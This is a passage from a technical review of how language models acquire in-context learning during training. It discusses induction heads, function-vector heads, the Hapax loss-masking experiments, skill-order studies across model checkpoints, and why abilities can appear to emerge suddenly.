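where $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. In "dax 7 wug 3 dax", the key at position 2 can then carry information about the first "dax", so the final "dax" can find it within a single layer. With this change, one-layer models developed a large token-loss difference, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models developed it earlier.

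The second intervention disabled heads in small trained models. In models built only from attention layers, induction heads accounted for nearly all of the difference in token loss.

The strong causal evidence therefore covers small models and a measure that combines every use of context. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models and described the evidence there as mainly correlational. They did give examples from a model with 13 billion parameters. One head that copied random sequences also attended to the matching words in English, French and German versions of a text. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines built from the same template as the current one. So a single head can do both literal copying and something more abstract, but the examples don't show whether learning one led to the other.

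### Extracting a task from a prompt

A model can't complete the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" by literal copying, because "Cairo" isn't in it. The model has to work out from the examples that the task is naming capitals and then recall Egypt's capital from its weights. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024), Todd and colleagues used "abstractive" for such tasks and "extractive" for tasks whose answer is in the prompt.

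Todd and colleagues, and independently Hendel and colleagues, found internal activations that encode the task itself. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, describe how to find the heads that produce them:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task $t$ and average the output of a head $a$. Call this average $\bar{a}^t$.
2. Shuffle the answers within each prompt, so that Greece might be paired with Beijing. The examples no longer show what the task is.
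3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$, but replace the head's output with $\bar{a}^t$. Measure how much the probability of the right answer $y$ goes up.

The head's score is this increase, averaged over many prompts and tasks:

$$S(a) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\; a := \bar{a}^t) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

The heads with the highest scores are the function-vector heads. Adding up their average outputs for one task gives that task's function vector.

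To use the vector, a researcher adds it to the model's internal vectors at some layer. When Yin and Steinhardt did this a third of the way through the layers, most models recovered most of the accuracy they had lost to shuffling. Pythia 2.8B, one of a family of openly released models, did not. The shuffled prompts still contained useless examples, but Todd and colleagues had shown that examples aren't needed. According to *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), inserting their antonym vector can make a model produce antonyms when the prompt contains no antonym examples.

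Function vectors could link few-shot and zero-shot abilities if an instruction produces the same vectors as a set of examples. Computing them is also a good candidate for a harder in-context operation than copying, because a function-vector head has to represent what several examples have in common, while an induction head has to find only one earlier token.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* found that, in three Pythia models, some of the heads this method selects support the task and others suppress it. Disabling all of them at once measures only their net effect, so it could understate how much the supporting heads matter.

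### Which heads a trained model relies on

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In each model they took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five.

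The scores were still related. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Someone who disables a model's induction heads will therefore also disable some heads that help represent the task, and may attribute the whole effect to the loss of copying.

To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt disabled the strongest induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. They had not used any of these tasks to find the function-vector heads.

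| Heads disabled | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads only | About the same loss as disabling random heads, in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger loss, in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads only | Large loss | Smaller loss |

The contrast in few-shot accuracy grew with model size, and in the smallest model both kinds of head mattered about equally. This largely explains why Olsson and colleagues reached a different conclusion, since they ran their ablations on small models and measured the token-loss difference.

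*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split between the two measures in three more models. It also found that models that gained layers during training, or applied the same layers repeatedly, relied more on induction heads than an ordinary model did.

Other researchers give induction heads a larger role. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2025) disabled a small share of the strongest induction heads, and performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to the overlap between the two kinds of head. The overlap probably explains part of the drop, but tasks about patterns of symbols may also depend on matching, unlike naming capitals.

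These ablations all used fully trained models, so they can't show whether induction heads helped function-vector heads develop. Evidence from the course of training is more relevant to that question.

### Heads that change function during training

Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. At about 2.1 million tokens per step, these points are roughly 2 billion and 34 billion tokens into training. Eight checkpoints are too few to date either event precisely, but the gap is far too large to result from that imprecision.

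Induction scores rose sharply during training and then levelled off or declined slightly, while function-vector scores rose gradually until the end. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, and then rose gradually. So the models were getting better at few-shot tasks long before their function-vector heads were strong. Something else must have contributed at that stage, and the induction heads are an obvious possibility.

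Yin and Steinhardt tracked individual heads through training and found that many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, comparable to those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no change in the opposite direction, since the heads that ended up as induction heads never had high function-vector scores.

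The capitals prompt suggests why a head might change in this way. At the final colon, an induction head attends to the answers after the earlier colons, "Athens" and "Beijing". A head that infers the task would presumably need to attend to the same answers, and would have to change only how it uses them, because copying "Athens" would be wrong. Yin and Steinhardt didn't test this explanation, but it would mean that a function-vector head can reuse the matching part of an induction head and has to discard the copying part.

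They offer two conjectures of their own. The first is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. A model would learn the simpler induction mechanism first, use it to develop the function-vector mechanism, and then rely largely on the latter for few-shot tasks. This fits the order of events, the one-way change, and the tendency of function-vector heads to sit in slightly deeper layers, where they could carry out more complex computations. But it doesn't account for the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training.

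The second conjecture is that function-vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. A head that seems to switch would be doing several things at once, and its induction score would fall only because its attention is divided among them. If so, heads with a high function-vector score and a low induction score shouldn't matter much. But disabling exactly those heads seriously hurt performance, so Yin and Steinhardt lean towards the first conjecture.

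Even if the first conjecture is true, it may not support the dependence claim. Some heads may have changed from one function to the other because they already attended to the right places, but other heads could have taken over the task if those had been unavailable. This seems possible because some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt therefore suggest removing induction heads during training to see how function-vector heads then develop.

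### Taking away the incentive to copy

That experiment was difficult. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, first penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, but the model still learned to copy by collecting the information from a neighbouring position. They then reset the weights of any head whose induction score rose above 0.3, and a model with 160 million parameters developed about three times as many induction heads as usual. When they also reset the training algorithm's stored information about those heads, training stalled.

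So their method, Hapax (from the Greek for "said once"), changes the training loss instead. It leaves a token out of the loss if the token completes a pair that has already occurred in the passage. In "dax 7 wug 3 dax 7", the last "7" completes a second "dax 7", so predicting it correctly doesn't lower the loss. The repeated text stays in the model's input.

Şahin and colleagues used the Pythia training recipe to train two 1-billion-parameter models, an ordinary model and a Hapax model, from scratch on the same 41.7 billion tokens. Hapax left out 31.7% of the tokens, which shows how repetitive ordinary text is. To check that the choice of tokens mattered and not just the number, they trained a third model for 5,000 steps with the same number of tokens left out at random. It repeated random sequences almost exactly as well as the ordinary model.

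The table shows how much copying Hapax removed and what happened to abstractive tasks. The count of heads above 80% includes any head that reached that level at some point in training. All other figures, except those in the first row, come from the end of training, at step 19,900.

| Measure | Ordinary | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads whose matching score ever exceeded 80%, out of 128 | 12 | 1 |
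| Heads that suppress the token to be copied, among the ten best at matching | 2 | 6 |
| Accuracy at choosing the first of five words | 95.6% | 17.1% |
| Average accuracy on 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the right answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Copying collapsed, but abstractive ability survived. It developed at about the same point in training in both models, with no sign of the delay that the dependence claim predicts. Function-vector heads still formed in the Hapax model, and disabling them still did more damage than disabling the heads best at matching.

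The last row of the table makes Hapax look better than it should. The task is to classify a text as positive or negative, so leaving the right answer out of the examples means that all five have the other label. The ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, but the examples suggested that every text gets the same label, so the drop doesn't clearly show a failure to learn the task.

Tasks where each question has its own answer give a fairer comparison, because the result is about the same either way. Hapax did better at putting verbs into the past tense (78% against 55%) and naming capitals (42% against 30%), but worse at capitalising whole words (59% against 78%). Both models were poor at translation. The main comparison used one run of each model, though two further runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

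The Hapax results also show that the loss bump, which Olsson and colleagues took as the start of in-context learning, was mostly the model learning to repeat text. The ordinary model showed the usual sudden rise in token-loss difference, while the Hapax model's score got worse over training. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the sudden rise disappeared from the ordinary model too, and the two models hardly differed.

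This is the most direct test of the dependence claim in language models so far, and the result counts against it. A model can lose most of its ability to copy and still learn abstractive tasks at the usual point in training. Kim and colleagues similarly found that training on retrieval did not significantly help with regression or parity. A defender of the claim could reply that those tasks offer nothing to look up, but that reply doesn't work here, because a few-shot prompt contains earlier examples to match.

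### Weaker heads or a different precursor

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that Hapax weakened induction heads without removing them. One head still reached a matching score above 80%, though gradually, over 1,800 steps. Some copying also came back. By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, which would put it at roughly 30% if the ordinary model stayed near its earlier level. If function-vector heads need only a weak induction head to develop, the experiment wouldn't have shown that dependence.

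Şahin and colleagues partly answer this with a stricter version of Hapax, which also leaves out near-repetitions, such as "National" with and without a space in front of it. Its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 89% lower than the ordinary model's. It could still name capitals about as well (29%), but its average accuracy on the abstractive tasks was only 10.9%, about half that of the ordinary model. This drop could be the damage that a defender of the hierarchy would expect, but the model may instead have had too little to learn from, because the stricter version left out more than half of all tokens, including many that have nothing to do with copying.

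A better reply is that Hapax mostly removed the copying part of the induction head and left some of the matching part. Six of the ten heads that matched best found the right token but made it less likely as the output. This is strange for an induction head, but a function-vector head may need to do something similar, since it has to attend to "Athens" without repeating it. If function-vector heads reuse the matching part rather than the copying part, the Hapax model still had some of it.

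Matching also seems to arise partly without any incentive to copy. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer from a partly trained model, in which some heads already attended to the previous token, and inserted it into an untrained network. The highest matching score in the later, untrained layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. This small increase shows that information about the previous token is enough to produce some tendency to match. Keeping track of the previous token is useful for more than copying, such as piecing together words that are split across several tokens.

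Heads that attend to the previous token could themselves be the precursor. Disabling the top two brought accuracy close to zero in the ordinary model. Accuracy fell less in the Hapax model, apparently because more heads shared the same function. So previous-token heads are important to the ordinary model, but a model can distribute their function differently.

This defence has a drawback. Neither matching without copying nor attending to the previous token in order to match it later improves a prediction by itself. If these are the real precursors, the dependence is again between parts of operations, as in Reddy's own experiment, rather than between one useful skill and the next.

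*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identifies another possible precursor, concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words or phrases by meaning instead of copying single tokens. They attend to the end of a multi-token word, where the model has presumably gathered the meaning of the whole word. These heads are responsible for tasks such as translating a word, while token-level heads are needed for copying nonsense.

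Token-level and concept-level induction heads work in parallel and largely independently. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues found in their 13-billion-parameter model may have been partly a concept-level head. It scored 0.85 for matching but only 0.20 for copying, while a head that copied literally scored 0.75 for matching and 0.89 for copying.

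Şahin and colleagues found that concept-level heads developed about equally well in the ordinary and Hapax models, so these heads could have provided whatever function-vector heads need. The stricter version of Hapax probably also removed some of the incentive for copying by meaning, because it treats tokens with similar vectors as repetitions. Yet it translated more accurately than the ordinary model (7.9% against 4.3%). That counts slightly against the idea, though such low accuracies are weak evidence.

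If copying by meaning doesn't depend on copying tokens, the two are parallel routes, not levels of a hierarchy. The claim that more complex skills depend on simpler ones would need evidence that concept-level heads help function-vector heads develop. The Hapax experiment didn't test this because it left the concept-level heads intact.

The way Hapax calculates the loss may also be a confound. It averages over the tokens that remain, so each counts about 46% more than in ordinary training. The Hapax model was thus trained more heavily on the predictions that abstractive tasks resemble, which might have offset any delay in those tasks from weakening the induction heads. The training runs also ended at step 19,900, not long after function-vector heads appeared in Yin and Steinhardt's models, so they can't show whether induction heads matter for the long improvement that follows.

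A stronger test would prevent matching and copying altogether while keeping the rest of training the same. According to Şahin and colleagues, Wang and Murfet showed in 2026 that changing the weight given to particular tokens can speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads. Their model had 3 million parameters, which is probably too small for most abstractive tasks, but the method might work in larger models.

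### Adding copying, and suppressing it later

If induction heads help more advanced skills develop, strengthening them early in training should help too. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried this by mixing short copying exercises into ordinary training text. Each exercise was a string of 20 random tokens, repeated once. The exercises were common at first and became rarer until they disappeared at the end of training.

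They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, keeping the amount of computation the same with and without the copying exercises. The exercises barely changed performance on standard few-shot benchmarks. At 0.5 billion parameters, for example, the average score was 23.9 with them and 23.6 without. On simpler tasks like those of Todd and colleagues, the exercises made little difference to the two smaller models, and the largest model did better without them.

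The models trained with exercises also depended less on their induction heads. Disabling the top 2% of these heads in the largest model lowered its score on the simpler tasks by 14.5%, compared with 19.5% for the model trained on natural text alone. Sabry and Belz conclude that training can make a mechanism more visible without making the model depend on it.

Sabry and Belz's experiment is a less informative test of the dependence claim than Hapax. The exercises made induction activity only slightly broader in the smaller models, and the largest model had fewer induction heads with the exercises (6) than without them (12). The exercises also made every model worse at predicting natural text, which might have hidden a benefit. Sabry and Belz measured only finished models, so they could not test the claim that a model learns the harder skill sooner.

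Copying might also do harm, as simpler strategies sometimes did in small networks. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested this with made-up words. A prompt might give the ending "or" for "big", "il" for "small", "um" for "one" and "nak" for "many". The model then sees three of the four combinations and has to produce the fourth, such as "big" and "many" for the word "wug". The right answer is "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the ending from the most similar example, "big" and "one", would answer "wug-or-um".

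Of the 17 models they tested, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight clearly preferred the right one and three were in between. Size didn't explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B got it right. The Pythia results are a reason for caution about the evidence on function vectors, because Yin and Steinhardt's training record and the Hapax experiment both rely on Pythia models or their recipe. These models might not show a dependence that appears only with harder skills.

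To test whether copying was holding a model back, Yang and colleagues continued training a partly trained model with 360 million parameters while penalising ten of the heads that favoured the copied answer. Those heads almost stopped attending to the misleading ending, but the model still didn't produce the right answer, and the misleading example still influenced it more than the question did. In related experiments, training worked when it used artificial documents that combined definitions of endings with tasks that required combining them.

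So in this case, the model had to learn to combine the endings through practice, and removing copying as a barrier wasn't enough. The experiment started from a model that could already copy, so it doesn't show whether copying had helped the model get that far.

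## The order in which language models acquire skills

If language models learn simple skills before harder ones, the pattern should hold for many skills and many models, not only for induction heads and function-vector heads. Researchers can test this because several developers have released checkpoints from the training of large models. Different models learn skills in much the same order, and usually learn the parts of a task before the whole. The rarer experiments that intervene in training give some evidence that one ability depends on another, but they also show that an early ability can hinder a later one.

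### Tasks with known parts

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that models learn skills in a stable order that is similar across models, with the components of a task learned before the task itself. They call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis.

They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a random string, changing "child" to "children", translating "hello" into French and naming a country's capital. They then chained simple operations into 38 composite tasks. Because they built the composites, they knew in advance which tasks each one contained. This avoids the circular reasoning of calling a skill simple because models learn it early.

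The models came from the Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 families and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues tested checkpoints from up to the first trillion tokens of training, and counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%. They then compared the order of learning in each pair of models using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average over 45 pairs was 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. (Their text gives the number of models as nine, but their table of correlations lists ten, and 45 pairs require ten.)

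Copying came first, along with simple questions about what a pronoun refers to. Changing letters to upper or lower case came next, then producing word forms such as plurals, then translation. Many of the composite tasks and the harder reasoning tasks came last or were never learned. The order doesn't seem to depend much on the training data, since the orders for the two LLM360 models had a correlation of 0.87 even though one was trained on much more code than the other.

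These results support the order claim but provide little evidence about early training. Liu and colleagues report a gap of roughly 20 billion tokens between checkpoints, although 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear at around 2 billion tokens and function-vector heads at around 34 billion, so both could appear within the first two gaps.

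### From "run" to "RUNNING"

One composite task is to turn "run" into "RUNNING". Its components are turning "run" into "running" and changing lowercase letters to capitals. Suppose a model first exceeds 80% accuracy on capitals after 40 billion training tokens and on "-ing" forms after 80 billion. If it first exceeds 80% on the composite at 80 billion tokens or later, the tasks are in order. If it does so at 60 billion, after capitals but before "-ing" forms, the result is a weak inversion. If it does so at 20 billion, before both components, the result is a strong inversion.

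The table shows how often each outcome occurred. The last column shows what we would expect if a composite and its two components came in random order with no ties.

| Outcome | Cases | Share | Share if random |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 54 | 71% | 33% |
| Weak inversion | 19 | 25% | 33% |
| Strong inversion | 3 | 4% | 33% |

The order is clearly not random, but the 71% figure is probably too high. Ties count as in order, and widely spaced checkpoints produce many ties. A composite task that a model never learns also can't come before its components. Twelve of the 38 composite tasks require writing a word backwards, and accuracy on such tasks usually stayed at zero. Liu and colleagues also don't explain how 38 composites give 76 cases.

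Some of the inversions may be equally misleading. All three strong ones involve giving the first letter of something. The component test uses a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites use single words, so the component may be the harder test. In one composite, the model must give the first letter of a word written backwards, which it can do by giving the word's last letter, without reversing anything. Even in the "RUNNING" task, the component test for capitals uses single letters, while the composite needs a whole word. So a model doesn't necessarily use the components that Liu and colleagues designed.

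### Why a stable order doesn't show dependence

A model can acquire a composite skill later than its components simply because there are more ways to get the composite wrong. Suppose a model gets "-ing" forms right 85% of the time and capitals right 85% of the time, and that its mistakes are independent. It then gets both right only 72% of the time, so it passes the 80% threshold on each component but not on the composite. To pass on the composite, it needs about 89% on each component. This delay comes from the threshold, and doesn't show that learning one component made the other, or the composite, easier to learn.

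Word frequency could also explain the order. "RUNNING" is much rarer in ordinary text than "running", and a word that is rare in one large collection of text is usually rare in others, so different models could learn skills in the same order even if no skill depends on another. Liu and colleagues only analysed existing checkpoints, so they couldn't rule this out.

The agreement also depends on the definition of learning. One definition uses a relative threshold, which a model passes when it reaches a given fraction of its own best accuracy on the task. The table shows the average correlation over 36 pairs of models for each definition.

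| When a task counts as learned | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy passes 50% | 0.86 |
| Accuracy stays above 80% for three checkpoints | 0.79 |
| Accuracy reaches half of the model's best | 0.53 |
| Accuracy reaches 80% of the model's best | 0.50 |

The second row is reassuring because some tests had only 10 or 20 questions, so a model could have crossed the threshold once with a few lucky answers. The last two rows are more of a problem, because for Pythia 1.4B and OLMo-2 13B the correlation was 0.66 with the original 80% threshold but only 0.08 with the relative one.

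Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds are misleading for weak models, because a model whose best accuracy is 10% would pass at 8%, when it can hardly do the task. This objection is reasonable, but a fixed threshold has the opposite problem. A model reaches 80% late, or never, on any task that is hard for it, even if most of its improvement came early. The high correlations may therefore show that the same tasks are hard for different models, more than that the models start learning each task at a similar point.

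All the tests relied on in-context learning, so a model had to work out the task as well as do it. It might have been able to write words in capitals for some time before it could work out from the prompt that it should.

### Predicting how a model learns a task

Liu and colleagues found another sign of structure inside the models when they represented each task by a vector. Tasks with similar vectors tended to have similar learning curves. In most models, a task's vector was the average internal state just before the model gave a correct answer. These vectors are closely related to function vectors, but only one model's vectors came from selected attention heads.

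To test this, they left out one composite task at a time and predicted its accuracy throughout training from the other tasks. The prediction is a weighted sum,

$$\hat{a}_c(t) = \sum_i w_i\, a_i(t)$$

where $a_i(t)$ is the accuracy on task $i$ at time $t$. The weights $w_i$ stay the same throughout training and depend only on the tasks' vectors. The similarity between tasks $i$ and $j$ is

$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

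which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards zero as they move apart. The constant $\sigma$ controls how quickly it falls.

The method worked well for the 26 composite tasks whose accuracy changed enough to be worth predicting, with an average error of about 11 percentage points across nine models. When Liu and colleagues predicted from the simple tasks alone, the average error rose to 24 points. The shape of the curves was still fairly predictable, as the squared correlation between predicted and actual curves fell only from 0.75 to 0.69 on average and rose in two models.

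They conclude that composite tasks have something in common that their components lack. Perhaps combining operations is a separate skill that a model has to learn. That would fit the experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which a model needed practice at combining word endings. But the full set of tasks also contains near-duplicates. The prediction for translating French into English capitals was almost perfect, and the set included the same task for Spanish. The method also needs correct answers to compute a task's vector, so it can reconstruct how a model learned a task but can't forecast a skill the model doesn't yet have.

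### Training on logic first

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) used 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks in an experiment that changed the training. They first trained a model with 254 million parameters to predict the next step of derivations in formal logic, using 2.5 billion tokens. They then discarded the vectors for the logical symbols, kept the rest of the network and trained it on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text.

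This model reached an average accuracy of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model that started from random weights. By the end of training, it averaged 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the model that started from random weights. A model trained first on nested brackets averaged 80.3%, and one trained first on exercises such as sorting averaged 76.8%, slightly worse than starting from random weights.

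So early training on one kind of material can speed up the learning of skills that look different, which gives some support to the dependence claim. But a formal derivation involves many operations, such as matching a rule to its premises and keeping track of variables, and the experiment doesn't show which ones helped. Cheng and colleagues also had only one full run for each kind of preparation.

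### Suppressing attention to grammar

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes a more targeted intervention on BERT, an older masked language model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads come to connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, which the paper calls syntactic attention structure.

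In ordinary training, syntactic attention appeared abruptly. Soon afterwards, the model improved sharply on a grammar test that involves choosing the correct sentence from pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". Guessing would score 50%.

To find out whether the grammar depended on the attention, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

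$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma_{ij}$$

The sum covers all pairs of grammatically related words, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the strongest attention from one word to the other in any head, added over both directions. A positive $\lambda$ penalises this attention and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
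|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention throughout training, the model was worse at grammar and still hadn't caught up after 300,000 steps. When they suppressed it only for a time, grammar still improved after the attention appeared, regardless of when that happened. These results are much better evidence that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention than the order in which the two appear. But their conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability is too strong, because the suppressed model still did better than guessing.

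Promoting syntactic attention, however, made little difference to grammar scores and greatly increased the loss. Chen and colleagues also compared 25 fully trained BERT models that differed only in random seed, and found no correlation between syntactic attention and grammar scores. Perhaps a model needs a certain amount of syntactic attention and gains nothing from more.

Suppressing syntactic attention with a penalty for only the first 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss at 100,000 steps. It also made syntactic attention appear sooner and more strongly once the penalty ended. Chen and colleagues explain this as competition between syntactic attention and another strategy, which seems to use more distant words and which improved the model early while syntactic attention was blocked. Using this other strategy briefly helped, but a model kept under the penalty too long never developed strong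 syntactic attention, even after the penalty was removed. The worst time to remove the penalty was at around 6,000 steps, while the model was switching to the other strategy. By 300,000 steps, the benefit of brief suppression was no longer statistically significant.

The penalty may have affected more than grammar. Grammatically related words are often close together, and the suppressed model attended much less to nearby words in general. It might have done badly on the grammar test because it couldn't use nearby words properly, whether or not they were grammatically related. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a closely related factor could be responsible. Even if they are right about the cause, the grammatical skill again depends on a part inside the network, not on another useful skill.

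### Continuing a task before being able to start it

Two abilities can also develop at different times within a single task without one depending on the other. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a small transformer on sequences of five-number vectors. In each sequence, every vector is a fixed rotation or reflection of the one before:

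$$x_{i+1} = U x_i$$

The matrix $U$ differs between sequences, so the network has to infer it from the prompt. A prompt contains pieces of several sequences, each with a label. When a label appears for the second time, its sequence resumes where it left off.

The network has to predict the first vector after the repeated label and then the ones that follow. It learned to predict the later vectors much earlier in training than the first. Its predictions of the first vector improved only after more than 10 million training examples, and then very sharply. This improvement began at about 15 million examples with one earlier sequence in the prompt, and at about 25 million with five.

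Daniels and colleagues found that the network has to use the label to predict the first vector, but can then recognise the sequence from the vector it has just seen. When they replaced the repeated label with the label of another sequence, the first prediction became much worse but the later ones hardly changed. They also built prompts in which all the sequences passed through the same vector when one resumed, so that only the label showed which one was continuing. The network then did badly on the second vector, even though it could use the label to predict the first.

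They then looked for the smallest part of the network that could make each prediction. Out of 32,936 connections, they found 200 that were enough for the first vector and a separate 40 that were enough for the second. This search used an earlier training run and a single arrangement of sequences, so it's weaker evidence than the experiments with labels.

In this task, it isn't obvious in advance which ability is simpler. Daniels and colleagues point out that using the label would seem easier to a person, yet the network learned to do it later. They also suggest that the earlier ability may have slowed learning of the later one by leaving less error to correct. The earlier ability doesn't seem to be a step towards the later one here.

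Daniels and colleagues found a similar gap in checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. The prompt gave two examples of translation between Spanish and English, with the meaningless labels "X:" and "Y:" in place of the language names. The model's accuracy on the second token of the translation rose gradually, but its accuracy on the first token stayed low until about 50,000 training steps and then jumped. When they used the labels "Spanish:" and "English:" instead, the gap disappeared. So before the jump, the model could already start a translation, but it couldn't yet infer from two examples that the task was to translate. In a test like those of Liu and colleagues, the same skill could therefore appear at different points in training depending on the wording of the prompt.

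### When the easy part hides the hard part

In a related task, models never learned the first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, gave models a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a centre. The prompt listed the connections in random order and named the point at the end of one arm. The model had to write out the path from the centre to that point.

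During training, a model sees the correct path up to the token it has to predict. After the first step, it can find each point by looking up the previous one in the list and copying the point connected to it. An induction head could do this. Only the first step requires knowing which arm leads to the correct end, and the model can work that out by looking up connections one at a time from that end back to the centre.

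The models learned the easy lookups and then guessed the first step. On graphs with five arms, they were correct about 20% of the time, even though they fitted their training examples perfectly. They succeeded when Bachmann and Nagarajan asked for the path in reverse, starting from the end. Hiding the correct path during training prevented the shortcut, and models then also learned the task on some of the easier graphs.

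This is a counterexample to the idea that simple operations lead to harder ones. The hard step consists of several lookups much like the easy one, but once the model can fill in the rest of the path with single lookups, those tokens no longer train it to do the full chain. Only the first token does, and its loss falls only if every lookup in the chain is right. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that, under certain assumptions, the search then grows exponentially with the length of the chain. With 10 candidate operations for each of five steps, for example, there would be 100,000 combinations to try.

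Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, later found several ways to train the same general type of model to solve the task, so the failure isn't inevitable. He attributes the difficulty to the task being so minimal that a model can't break it into subtasks. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' proof that long chains become learnable once the training data includes shorter ones. A model that has learned a single lookup may still need training examples that reward two lookups in a row before it can learn five.

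## Whether a chain of skills produces a jump

Even if learning each in-context operation helps a network learn the next, its abilities may grow in a series of steps, without a sudden jump overall. The claim that a chain of skills produces a jump therefore needs separate evidence. There are also several other explanations for sudden rises that don't involve a chain.

### Shrinking waits

When each operation in a chain takes half as long to learn as the one before, the last few arrive almost together, as in the earlier example of five operations. In general, if the first wait is $w$ and each later wait is $r$ times the one before, skill $n$ arrives at

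$$t_n = w\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

If the first skill takes 10 units of training and each later wait is half the one before ($r = 0.5$), the skills arrive at 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and any further skills would arrive before 20. With $r = 0.9$, they arrive at about 10, 19, 27 and 34, which is hard to distinguish from even spacing at 10, 20, 30 and 40. So a cascade won't look sudden if each skill only slightly shortens the wait for the next.

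Skills learned at a steady pace can also seem to arrive suddenly, even on a test that doesn't require every skill in the chain. Researchers often plot training on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. If ten skills arrive after 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 units of training, six of them fall in about the last 30% of the axis, so learning seems to speed up even though its pace is constant.

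Few experiments have measured the waits between skills in a chain, and in the best examples so far, the waits get longer. In the simulation by Abbe and colleagues, the later plateaus were far longer than the first, and in the Pythia models, function-vector heads appeared long after induction heads. Neither example fairly tests the claim that a chain produces a jump, because Abbe and colleagues chose how many variables each term added, and function-vector heads may not depend on induction heads.

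### All-or-nothing scoring

Some jumps come from how a test is scored. If a task takes ten steps and a model earns credit only when every step is right, steady progress on the steps produces a sudden rise in the score.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that this explains many of the abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. They assume that the loss per token falls smoothly as a power of the model's size $N$. The probability $p$ of getting one token right, and the accuracy on an answer of $L$ tokens, are then

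$$p(N) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right), \qquad \text{accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^L$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ a negative one. The second formula treats errors on different tokens as independent. They aren't, as Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge, but the formula reproduces the shape of the published graphs.

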